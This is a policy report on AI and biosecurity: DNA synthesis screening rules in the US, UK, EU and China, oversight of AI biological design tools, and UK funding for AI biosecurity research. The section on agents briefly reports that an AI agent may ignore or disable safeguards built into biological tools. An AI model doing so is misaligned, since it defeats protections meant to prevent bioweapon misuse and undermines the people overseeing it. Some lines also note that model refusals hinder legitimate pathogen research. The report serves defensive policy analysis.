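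The framework stayed in place after President Trump revoked the order behind it, Biden's AI order, in January 2025. In May, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and called for proposals for legislation within 180 days. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the call for legislation because the government needed clearer authority from Congress to regulate DNA orders that involve no federal funding.

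The replacement arrived 15 months late, which left companies unsure what to do. In early October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned that the stricter version of the old framework was about to take effect. Providers would have to recognise sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. The promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. Other observers thought the old framework was already defunct, including ChinaTalk, whose *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* said the administration had "nixed" it.

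The new policy of 5 November 2026 ended this uncertainty, at least on paper. It still works through federal money, but it replaces companies' own assurances with outside checks. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, sets out the main duties:

- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that NIST has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
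- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Screening systems must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns that they can't resolve.
- Besides writing the standards, NIST must maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers and screening systems by posing as an attacker.

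A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also invokes the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. These penalties give universities a strong reason to monitor what their staff buy.

### Will the American policy work?

Scientists who work on biosecurity have mostly welcomed the policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who sees the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also approves, but finds some of the key wording vague and expects a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers.

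Funding may be the biggest practical problem. The government is phasing in the policy over 340 days, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Almost everything in the policy depends on NIST, but NIST's duties under it are "subject to the availability of funding", and 王 reports that Endy doubts whether the money will come. If NIST cannot verify enough screening systems in time, the government will have to delay the purchasing rule or leave researchers with too few certified suppliers.

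The policy does not cover buyers without federal money. Suppliers that also serve federally funded buyers might screen everyone for convenience, but they are not required to. Those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for certification. The policy also encourages manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines but does not require it, which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University has pointed out as a weakness. She regards screening as only one of many measures and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

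Only Congress can close the largest of these gaps. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders. It would also create a site at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House of Representatives has a narrower bill. NTI wants Congress to combine the two, cover every supplier that sells in the American market or exports from it, and require binding rules within a year of passage.

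The proposal has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with many scientists and former officials, signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for compulsory screening and record-keeping. The letter describes "a rare moment of agreement", as quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The major American DNA companies have also endorsed a law covering the whole market.

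AI companies that support compulsory screening would pay almost nothing for it, because DNA providers would do the work. Providers that already screen would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on their competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, among the main policy challenges. But the argument for a law does not depend on its supporters' motives. If one provider's failure can defeat everyone else's precautions, a rule that covers only some customers is much less effective than one that covers all of them.

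### Britain, the EU and China

The UK government chose a voluntary approach to screening DNA orders in October 2024. Its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country, and lists AI among the technologies that could make misuse more likely. In a separate policy paper, the government describes the added risk from wider access to synthetic DNA as small, which may partly explain why it did not make screening mandatory.

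Ministers have since moved closer to a law. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) records that in February 2026 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament only that his department (DSIT) was monitoring how many people followed the guidance. DSIT and RAND Europe have also surveyed providers about the guidance. By August, unnamed sources were saying that ministers might amend existing laws to require screening, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. That fits the government's July plan to look at options for legislation, but neither is a commitment to pass a law.

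In its Biotech Act of December 2025, the European Commission proposed an EU-wide rule requiring sellers of certain biotechnology products, including some synthetic DNA, to check that customers have a legitimate need and to report suspicious transactions. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the text before it can take effect. If they adopt it in this form, the EU would go further than the United States, because the rule would apply regardless of who paid for the research.

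China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers to register important equipment and special biological agents that appear on an official control list, and forbids individuals from buying or owning them. For listed items, this is stricter than anything in the American policy. But the law does not itself impose a general duty on companies to screen DNA orders, and it is unclear how far later Chinese rules do so.

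| | Main rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; ministers are considering a law |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Nobody until adoption; then sellers across the EU |
| China | Biosecurity Law of 2021 | Buyers of listed equipment and agents |

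Differences between countries' screening rules matter because DNA is easy to ship. China has about 34% of the world's synthetic DNA providers, according to ChinaTalk, which calls for putting screening on the agenda of the US-China talks. It argues that screening places little burden on AI developers and that neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

American rules could also spread without a treaty. A foreign provider that wants American customers would have to meet American standards, and Hopkins thinks this economic pressure might achieve more than diplomacy. She recommends aligning the American requirements with ISO standards, which would let a provider satisfy several countries with one system. The present policy creates less pressure than a law would, because a foreign provider can still sell to American customers who take no federal money without meeting the standards.

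### Where the two fields meet

Few organisations deal with both AI models and DNA orders. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, focuses on AI models. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members compare methods for testing and securing their models and have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. Besides its brief on biological tools, the Forum has proposed how companies should report the results of biological tests.

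The Frontier Model Forum has no power over its members, but its papers may still be influential. The EU's Code of Practice expects a developer's safety framework to be at least as good as the best current practice, and the Forum helps define that standard by describing current practice. DNA companies are not members, so the Forum is not the right body to decide how an AI model's safeguards and a DNA provider's checks should work together.

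The AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI runs, brings together people who work on AI and on DNA screening. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, it has more than 25 members, including people from Google DeepMind, the DNA company Twist Bioscience, IBBIS and Sentinel Bio. Brian Tse of Concordia AI in Beijing and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University are also members, giving the forum a link to China that the Network of AI institutes lacks. One working group studies biological design tools, and the other studies future risks and evaluations.

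The AIxBio forum has published regular reviews of new research and a statement on the risks, which more than 35 experts signed in 2025. These can help people in the two fields agree on what the problem is. But its members speak for themselves or their organisations, and no government or provider has to follow their recommendations.

A formal link between ISO's committees on AI (SC 42) and biotechnology (TC 276) could get the same definitions and tests into both sets of standards. The committees could set one up easily, since ISO committees often appoint liaisons to exchange drafts and attend each other's meetings. SC 42 already works jointly with ISO's committee on health informatics. It is unclear whether SC 42 has any arrangement with TC 276, and the standards that the two have published so far do not depend on each other.

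AI testing and DNA screening may be most closely connected inside NIST, which houses CAISI, runs the research programme described in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* and has to test screening systems. If CAISI found that a new model could design sequences that those systems might miss, it could warn colleagues at NIST, who could change the tests and alert suppliers within weeks. NTI's account of the policy mentions no requirement for the two groups to work together, so cooperation will depend on NIST's managers and on whether Congress funds the staff.

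## Who oversees AI tools built for biology?

No regulator appears to be specifically responsible for biological AI tools such as AlphaFold and Evo 2. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't cover most of them. American and British controls mainly apply later, when someone orders DNA or works with a dangerous biological agent. A tool's developers, often a university research group, therefore usually decide for themselves whether to assess it, restrict it or release it freely.

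### How far the tools fall below the thresholds

Evo 2, the genome model, is one of the largest biological tools, so if the EU's thresholds exclude it, they will exclude nearly all the others. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per unit of training data, which gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

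| Threshold | Operations | Evo 2 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: one of two signs that a model is general-purpose | 10^23 | About 22 times as much |
| US order of 2023, for models trained mainly on biological sequences (revoked) | 10^23 | About 22 times as much |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | About 22% |
| California and New York | 10^26 | About 2% |

Most biological tools are far smaller. Epoch AI's estimates for training runs of such tools range from 10^17 operations, about a day of computing on one graphics processor, to 10^24. Universities can afford all but the largest runs and produce the great majority of published models, although companies are more prominent among the best-known ones.

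A model must count as general-purpose before the EU considers whether it poses systemic risk, no matter how much computing power was used to train it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two signs that a model is general-purpose: its training used more than 10^23 operations, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 easily meets the first but not the second, because it generates DNA sequences.

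Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that lacks one of the signs may still count as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Narrow models, such as those for speech transcription, don't count however much computing they used, according to the law firm Freshfields. Evo 2 can do many different tasks, but all of them are in biology, and there is no public decision on whether that is general enough.

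If the Commission decided that Evo 2 was a general-purpose model and designated it as a systemic risk, the AI Office could demand an evaluation, but a good one might not exist. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Commission's research service, concludes that the AI Act relies on methods that nobody has yet developed for assessing biological models.

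The United States briefly had a rule that suited these tools better. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). Developers of models above that threshold would have had to tell the government about their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out.

A lower threshold would still be a crude measure. The amount of computing predicts a chatbot's abilities fairly well, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether this holds for biological tools. Epoch AI thinks progress in biology depends more on good data. A threshold low enough to catch every small but dangerous tool would also catch hundreds of harmless ones.

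*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents for other rules that might apply to protein design tools. It found none with an enforceable requirement that takes effect before someone tries to make the protein. One of the closest matches was the 2024 American framework for screening DNA orders, which applied when a researcher bought DNA, not when a model produced the design. The dashboard was a hackathon project without independent legal review, so it may have missed something.

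### What the Global Risk Index measured

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025, ranks tools by what they can do rather than by how much computing power they used. RAND Europe produced it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026) explains the method in *Global Risk Index*.

The researchers defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They found 1,131 tools through literature searches and suggestions from experts, then narrowed these to 57 state-of-the-art tools that covered a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. They assessed each tool's capabilities, maturity and accessibility, and combined the results into a single score.

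RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29, about half, needed no immediate action.

These results are the source of a widely quoted figure in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues write that 23% of the highest-performing tools (13 Red tools out of 57) had high misuse potential, and that 61.5% of those (eight of the 13) were fully open source.

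The share of biological AI tools that are dangerous is unknown, because the researchers scored only 57 of the 1,131 they found. The 13 Red tools are 23% of those scored and about 1% of all those found, but the unscored tools could include more. Even for the most advanced tools, 23% is a shaky estimate, since the researchers picked the 57 for variety and not at random.

The figure for open tools needs similar care because availability counts towards the score. An open tool is therefore more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable one that its developer keeps private. The Index is a reasonable list of tools to examine first, but it can't show whether developers are especially careless with the dangerous ones.

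The Index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues take this to be a deliberate precaution, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the scores. The list will also become outdated quickly, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, as Zakaria notes.

RAND has been developing an observatory to keep the assessments current. It would publish summaries and give governments more detail. Developers could use a calculator to estimate the risk of their own tool and find suitable safeguards, though the result would not certify the tool as safe. The observatory could warn officials early, but it could not compel developers to act.

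### How many tools have safeguards, and how many are open?

Very few biological AI tools have any documented protection against misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite 3% of 375 tools, a figure that does not come from the Index. It probably comes from an earlier Epoch AI database of more than 360 models. Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that less than 3% of those models had such protection.

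Epoch AI's newer survey found safeguards in 3.2% of 1,196 models, but over half of the models with safeguards are leading language models, such as GPT-5.2. Without those, the share drops to 1.4%, or about 17 models. Epoch AI mostly used AI software to read the scientific papers, and the survey would have missed any safeguard that a developer didn't describe.

Many of these tools do things like predict how a drug binds to a protein and may not need safeguards, so a low share is not alarming in itself. The number of the 13 Red tools that have safeguards would be more useful, but neither RAND's public summary nor Zakaria's presentation gives it.

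Sources also disagree about how open the tools are. Bengio and colleagues say that most are open-weight, while Epoch AI found open weights for only 23%. The AI software may have missed weights that developers released separately from their papers. Ruiz Serra and colleagues studied a different set of 480 models and found that developers had disclosed neither weights nor training code for nearly half of them.

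Weights matter less for a small tool than for a chatbot because a small tool can be cheap to retrain. In Epoch AI's survey, 58% of models came with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data.

### Who could restrict a tool, and who has done it

**Managed access** lets people use a tool without making it available for everyone to download. NTI's framework, summarised in *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, has three elements: sorting tools by risk, giving different users different levels of access, and checking that users are who they say they are and have a legitimate purpose. Developers can do this themselves, and a funder or government could require it. Google DeepMind already limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers, according to Bengio and colleagues. A large company can afford the staff to check applicants, but a university group of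 five probably can't, so managed access may need a shared service that vets users for many tools.

**Controls on data** apply before a model is trained. The laboratories and databases that hold sensitive biological data could limit who receives it, and governments or funders could tell them to. The clearest examples so far are voluntary. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3, a protein model, left some pathogen data out of training. This protects less once a model's weights are public, because further training can restore the missing ability, according to Epoch AI.

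Some biological databases already control access. GISAID, a large database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms, though it does this to protect the rights of contributing laboratories, not to prevent misuse. At least 38 models in the survey used its data. Extending such controls to all existing data would be hard, since Ruiz Serra and colleagues count more than 100 separate repositories of training data. Controls make more sense for new laboratory measurements on dangerous pathogens, which are expensive and which few laboratories could produce. Those laboratories and their funders can decide on access before anyone publishes the results.

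**Funders' conditions** suit this field because universities do most of the work. A funder could ask every applicant who plans to build a biological tool to assess its risks before releasing it. American funders already attach conditions to research on dangerous pathogens, but Manlangit and colleagues found that these cover an AI-generated design only when it becomes part of research on specified agents or activities. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy that sets those conditions. Grant conditions wouldn't apply to companies that pay for their own research, and those companies build many of the most capable tools.

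**Journal rules** could require authors to explain how they assessed a tool, or let editors withhold details. The editors of several leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, agreed in 2003 that a paper's potential harm could sometimes justify changing or not publishing it. But journals face more pressure to share details than to withhold them. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the full code, more than 1,000 scientists protested that they couldn't check or build on the work. Google DeepMind released the code that November and let academics apply for the weights. Withholding details may also achieve little, since AISI and SecureBio found that coding agents could rebuild two simpler tools almost as well from an abstract as from the full paper.

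**Built-in safeguards** include training a tool to refuse some requests and marking its output so others can trace it. NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools* treats built-in safeguards and managed access as the two main ways to protect these tools. Only the developer can build safeguards in, though a law or a grant could require it. Of the 17 or so specialised models with safeguards in Epoch AI's survey, about two-thirds used safety techniques after the main training and about a third filtered their training data. Only about one filtered requests or outputs during use, the usual method for leading chatbots. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers haven't thoroughly tested many of these safeguards.

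### What changes when an agent runs the tools

Many biological tools are hard to use because a scientist has to choose the right one, prepare the data, write code and interpret the output. General-purpose AI agents can increasingly do these things, so the difficulty now offers less protection. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief cites a RAND study from June in which agents could already handle the first steps of choosing and operating several tools.

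The Frontier Model Forum expects two kinds of harm from combining AI agents with biological design tools. People with less training could do work that used to need a specialist, and experts could do more than before, for instance by having an agent run several design tools together and improve the result over many rounds. Testing the agent and the tool separately could miss both harms, so the Forum wants developers to test the agent and tool together. It also wants tests of whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool or restore an ability that its developers had removed.

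Agents also weaken safeguards inside the tools. A RAND experiment reported by the Frontier Model Forum suggests that such safeguards are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because an agent may ignore or disable them. The Forum therefore recommends protections for the general-purpose model, the software around it, the biological tool and the computers they run on. For riskier work, these could include limits on access, records of what the agent did and human review. Monitoring a conversation isn't enough when the signs of misuse may be spread across many steps of code and data.

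Running a biological tool through an AI agent could partly close the legal gap, because the agent usually runs on a general-purpose model. If that model poses systemic risk, its developer has duties under the AI Act, even though the tool's maker has none. The AI Office could ask the developer how its model behaves with biological tools attached. This oversight works less well if the agent runs on an open-weight model, because the developer can't see or stop what users do with it.

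The Frontier Model Forum also says that AI developers are not in a position to monitor biological tools in general. That is a fair point, but it also suits the Forum's members because it limits what anyone can expect of them. The brief calls for coordination between companies, governments and researchers but doesn't say who should do the monitoring.

Some companies have already limited public access to agents that use biological tools. Researchers interviewed by NTI suggested that the safeguards often hindered legitimate work.

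### Is restriction worth the cost?

Scientists have good reasons to share these tools. Others can check an open model for mistakes and dangerous abilities, and improve it. Ruiz Serra and colleagues name limits on outside assessment as one drawback of the secrecy they found. Sharing also saves work. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey build on an earlier one, and 58 of them use a single family of protein models, ESM-2. If its developers had kept ESM-2 private, many of the groups that built on it might have had to start again or give up.

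Biological models also have medical benefits. In 2025 one suggested a new way to treat cancer, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Restrictions on data about dangerous viruses would most hinder the people developing vaccines and treatments against those viruses.

Supporters of restriction reply that they want to limit only a few tools. About half of the tools in the Index needed no action, even though the researchers had selected them from the most advanced. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that developers of general-purpose models test how safe each model is before deciding how openly to release it. Under managed access, a vaccine researcher could still use a restricted tool. But if approval takes months, or mostly goes to well-known institutions in rich countries, the harm to science could be large.

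A harder objection is that restrictions may not work. Developers in 76 countries made the 1,131 tools that Zakaria describes, and even the 57 finalists came from 24 countries, so one government can control only some of them. Nobody can take back a tool once people have downloaded it, and coding agents may be able to rebuild some of the simpler tools that developers keep private. The National Academies' committee also found limits in the tools of early 2025, which weakens the case for restrictions now.

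These objections are strong for simple tools and those already in circulation, where screening DNA orders is a better protection, but weaker for the most capable new tools. In tests by AISI and SecureBio, no coding agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, even with the original training data, which a developer can withhold. Restricting such tools could at least delay misuse, and a developer can always lift the restrictions later.

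A good first step would be for funders to require a short risk assessment before release, with closer review only for tools that raise concern. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had a documented assessment, and most of those were leading language models. An assessment would take a research group some time, but it wouldn't stop the group from publishing a harmless tool.

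## Who pays for this work, and how much of it goes to biology?

Few of the bodies that deal with AI and biology publish what they spend on biology alone. Britain is the main exception, because in October 2026 its government promised £165 million specifically for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million more, mostly in credits for using their own systems. Research funders can also influence the work by attaching safety conditions to their grants.

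### What Britain announced in October 2026

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) splits the £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative into two parts. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million to develop AI tools against outbreaks. The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. The Treasury doesn't name the bodies that will spend the £65 million, but Britain's agencies for public health, animal and plant health, and defence science are all part of the initiative.

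AISI, which tests AI models, gets a further £120 million for all its work, including cybersecurity. The Treasury gives no figure for biology.

The Budget on 28 October didn't change these sums. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts the AI security part of the package at more than £415 million, so the biosecurity initiative accounts for about 40% of it. Not all of that 40% is for dangers that come from AI, since better surveillance and faster vaccines help against any outbreak, including natural ones. The government hasn't said how much it will spend on threats that AI makes worse.

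The announcements also don't say how many years the money covers. Stan (2026) pointed this out about the Lab's £100 million in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, published the day the government announced the money. The Treasury gives a period of three years for at least one smaller item, £23 million for research on AI's economic effects. Without a period for the biosecurity money, nobody can work out the Lab's annual budget.

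A separate £1 billion will pay for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, which the government announced under its 2025 National Security Strategy. These government laboratories will deal with deliberate, accidental and natural outbreaks, and AI is not their main purpose. According to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, the first centre, at Weybridge, will start limited work from 2027 and be fully operational by 2034. The same three agencies belong to both the network and the AI initiative, but adding the £1 billion to the £165 million would make Britain's spending on AI and biology look about seven times as large as it is.

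### What the other budgets show

AISI has the most detailed published budget of the AI institutes discussed here. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 to maintain its existing work. DSIT warned that these figures were only a guide, because it might move money between years or programmes. The extra £120 million equals half of what DSIT had planned for the four years from 2026/27. If the government spread it evenly over the last three of those years, AISI's annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

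All these plans list AISI's budget as a single line. The Chem-Bio team's share depends on how many people it employs, how much computing it uses and whether it is paying for a laboratory study that year, and none of this is public. In March 2025, AISI also opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000. DSIT's announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, includes misuse of AI among the topics but sets no amount aside for biology.

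Other governments' figures are no more specific. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024, and Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own in 2025. The EU AI Office's staff costs are part of the European Commission's budget. In 2025 the Commission also offered six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, for outside help with evaluating general-purpose models, and one of them covers CBRN risks.

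The BWC's members share the cost of its tiny budget, which the philosopher Toby Ord put at $1.4 million a year in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Richard Guthrie estimates that the first phase of reform would cost two to three times the budget, or roughly $3 million to $4 million a year if the budget is still about that size. The money for Britain's new Lab could pay for that for about 30 years, though the obstacles to reform are mainly political.

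Companies and philanthropists also fund this work. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in setting up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research. Biosecurity is one of its subjects. The main philanthropic funders of biosecurity include Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The British government also hopes to attract philanthropic money for the Lab, according to the Cabinet Office, but has not named a donor or an amount.

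A dash in the table means that the figure is not established, not that it is zero. "Not separated" means that biology has no separate published figure.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Period | Form | Share for biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | AISI | £66m, then £60m a year | 2025/26, then 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Cash | Not separated |
| UK government | AISI, additional | £120m | Not stated | Cash | Not separated |
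| UK government | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Not stated | Cash | All |
| UK government | Surveillance and countermeasures | £65m | Not stated | Cash | All |
| OpenAI | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Not stated | Computing and model credits | All |
| Anthropic | AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £100m | Not stated | Model credits, access and technical support | All |
| Nvidia | British AI safety research | $250m | – | Computing power | Not separated |
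| AISI | Outside researchers | £5m | Opened in March 2025 | Grants | Not separated |
| US government | CAISI | About $10m | 2026 | Cash | Not separated |
| Canadian government | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | Cash | Not separated |
| Australian government | Australia's institute | A$29.9m | – | Cash | Not separated |
| European Commission | Contractors for the AI Office | About €9m | Offered in 2025 | Cash | One of six contracts covers CBRN |
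| BWC members | The treaty's meetings and support unit | About $1.4m (2020 figure) | Each year | Cash | All, but not separated for AI |
| – | UN scientific panel on AI | – | – | – | – |
| AI companies and philanthropists | AI Safety Fund | More than $10m | From October 2023 | Cash | Not separated |
| Coefficient Giving | NTI's work on biosecurity and biosafety | – | – | Grant | All |

These amounts don't add up to a meaningful total. Some are yearly budgets and others cover several years or an unknown period. Some are credits rather than cash, and most of the institutes' money is for AI risks in general. AISI's grants also come out of public money, so adding them to its budget could count the same pounds twice.

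### Comparing the Lab with CAISI

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in the spring that CAISI would receive about $10 million in 2026. The £100 million for Britain's new Lab is about $134 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That is about 13 times the CAISI figure, but Britain may not be spending 13 times as much on the Lab as the United States spends on CAISI.

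The Lab's $134 million can't be compared directly with CAISI's $10 million, because the first is a total and the second is an annual budget. If the Lab's money has to last four years, it comes to about $33 million a year, a little over three times CAISI's budget. Over ten years, it comes to about $13 million a year, or about a third more than CAISI's budget. Both periods are guesses, since the government hasn't said how long the money has to last.

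An organisation with a grant that lasts several years can offer longer jobs and start studies that take more than a year. One with a yearly budget doesn't know how much it will get the next year, although its funding may continue for much longer than a grant would.

The Lab will develop defences against disease, while CAISI tests AI models for several kinds of risk, so only part of CAISI's $10 million goes to biology. CAISI can also get help from other American agencies, whose spending on this work isn't included in that figure. It is unclear whether any of the $10 million would pay for NIST's new duties on DNA screening.

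A fairer comparison is between CAISI and AISI, which both test models. DSIT had planned £60 million (about $80 million) for AISI in 2026/27, about eight times CAISI's $10 million budget, and the extra £120 million will probably widen the gap. The New York Times compares CAISI's $10 million with £360 million (about $480 million) for AISI, which is 48 times as much, but given DSIT's plan for 2026/27, the £360 million must cover several years.

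Even AISI can't match what companies pay. Staff below its senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies. A larger budget would let AISI hire more people, buy more computing power and run more laboratory studies, but it might still lose some of the specialists it needs most.

### What a credit is worth

The government says the Lab has up to £300 million in backing, but only a third of that is government cash. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits. Anthropic's contribution of up to £100 million also includes access to its models and technical support. The Lab can spend the credits on using the companies' own models (WAM, 2026).

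A credit usually costs the company less than its face value. The companies haven't published what the credits will cost them, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company spends 40p on chips, electricity and staff for every £1 of use it sells, and the Lab uses £75 million of a £100 million credit. The credit would then cost the company about £30 million, or more if computing were so scarce that the company had to turn away paying customers to serve the Lab.

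The credit may be worth less than its face value to the Lab as well. If the Lab would otherwise have spent £20 million of its own money on that company's models, the credit frees £20 million for other things. The other £55 million of use may still be valuable, but the Lab would not have paid full price for it. Model credits can't pay for scientists, laboratory equipment or vaccine safety trials, or for a rival's model, even if it is better at the task.

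Access to models, however, may be worth more than list prices suggest. Both companies promise the Lab "trusted access", and OpenAI's offer covers its most capable relevant models. Ordinary versions of these models may refuse to answer legitimate questions about dangerous pathogens, and a vaccine researcher can't always pay to get around that. Researchers can often use computing power to run software from several developers, so Nvidia's offer of $250 million in computing could support a wider range of safety research than model credits, though no share of it is reserved for biology.

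These sums are modest for the companies. Anthropic's operating expenses were more than $12 billion last year, according to CNA. Its credits and services for the Lab would be about 1% of that, even if they were counted at full face value and all provided in a single year.

### Should AI developers pay for protection against AI risks?

There is a good argument for taking the companies' help. They profit from systems that may make biological attacks easier, so it is fair that they pay towards the defence. If they gave nothing, the Lab would probably have to buy access from them with taxpayers' money. The Lab also won't have to judge whether their models are safe, and it will have more than one supplier.

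The Lab could become dependent on its donors. Its researchers might build their methods around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because those are free, and then face large bills when the credits run out. They might choose projects that need a lot of AI over cheaper measures such as better ventilation. They might also hesitate to say in public that a donor's model had performed badly or helped someone do harm. Meanwhile, the companies get good publicity and regular contact with officials.

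People also move between government and the companies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, now leads Anthropic's international affairs and praised the government's foresight in opening the Lab. This isn't evidence of impropriety, and a former official may help a company understand what a government needs. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic but sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after he joined the institute.

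Some philanthropic money also has ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports much of Coefficient Giving's work, was an early investor in Anthropic.

The companies' contributions seem acceptable for a body that develops vaccines and warning systems, provided that public money pays for its core staff. They would be much harder to defend for a body that evaluates AI models. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The government funds AISI, which helps, but AISI still needs developers' permission to test unreleased models.

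The government could reduce the risk by publishing the terms of the credits, especially how long they last, whether a company can withdraw them and whether it has any say over what the Lab publishes. Another option would be a compulsory fee, like those that drug companies pay to medicines regulators. Critics argue that such fees make regulators too eager to please the industry, but a company couldn't stop paying one because it disliked a finding.

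### How funders can act as regulators

A funder can set rules for researchers without a law. It can refuse a risky project, pay for better safety measures or write conditions into the grant agreement. The International Bio Funders' Compact, for example, is a group of research funders committed to biosafety and biosecurity. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, written through the Compact, describes a three-step review for proposals that have already passed a check of their scientific merit.

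The funder first screens the proposal quickly for work with pathogens that could cause an epidemic, changes to a biological agent that could make it more harmful on a large scale, and agents whose risk to the population is unknown. Proposals with none of these go through only the usual safety and ethics checks, which keeps the burden on most scientists small.

The second step is a detailed assessment of the others. The applicant must show that the work will be safe and secure, that measures are in place to minimise the remaining risk, and that the public can expect substantial health benefits soon, with a plausible plan to share them fairly. There must also be no safer way to achieve the same public health aim, so a scientist with a good question and a safe laboratory may still be denied the grant.

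If the project passes, the third step is to agree on precautions. The funder checks the laboratory's safety standards, its security plan and its plan for handling sensitive results before publication. If the applicant has no plan to pause work and notify the funder after an unexpectedly dangerous result, the funder should require one before the project starts. The guidance also recommends buying DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, so a funder can support synthesis screening even in a country with no law on it.

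In its guidance, NTI tells funders to put compliance requirements in their agreements and take reasonable steps to see that researchers follow them. These requirements can matter as much as a law to a university group that depends on grants, but they are less effective against someone who can find another funder or pay for the work alone. Not every member of the Compact necessarily endorses the guidance, so two members could treat the same proposal differently.

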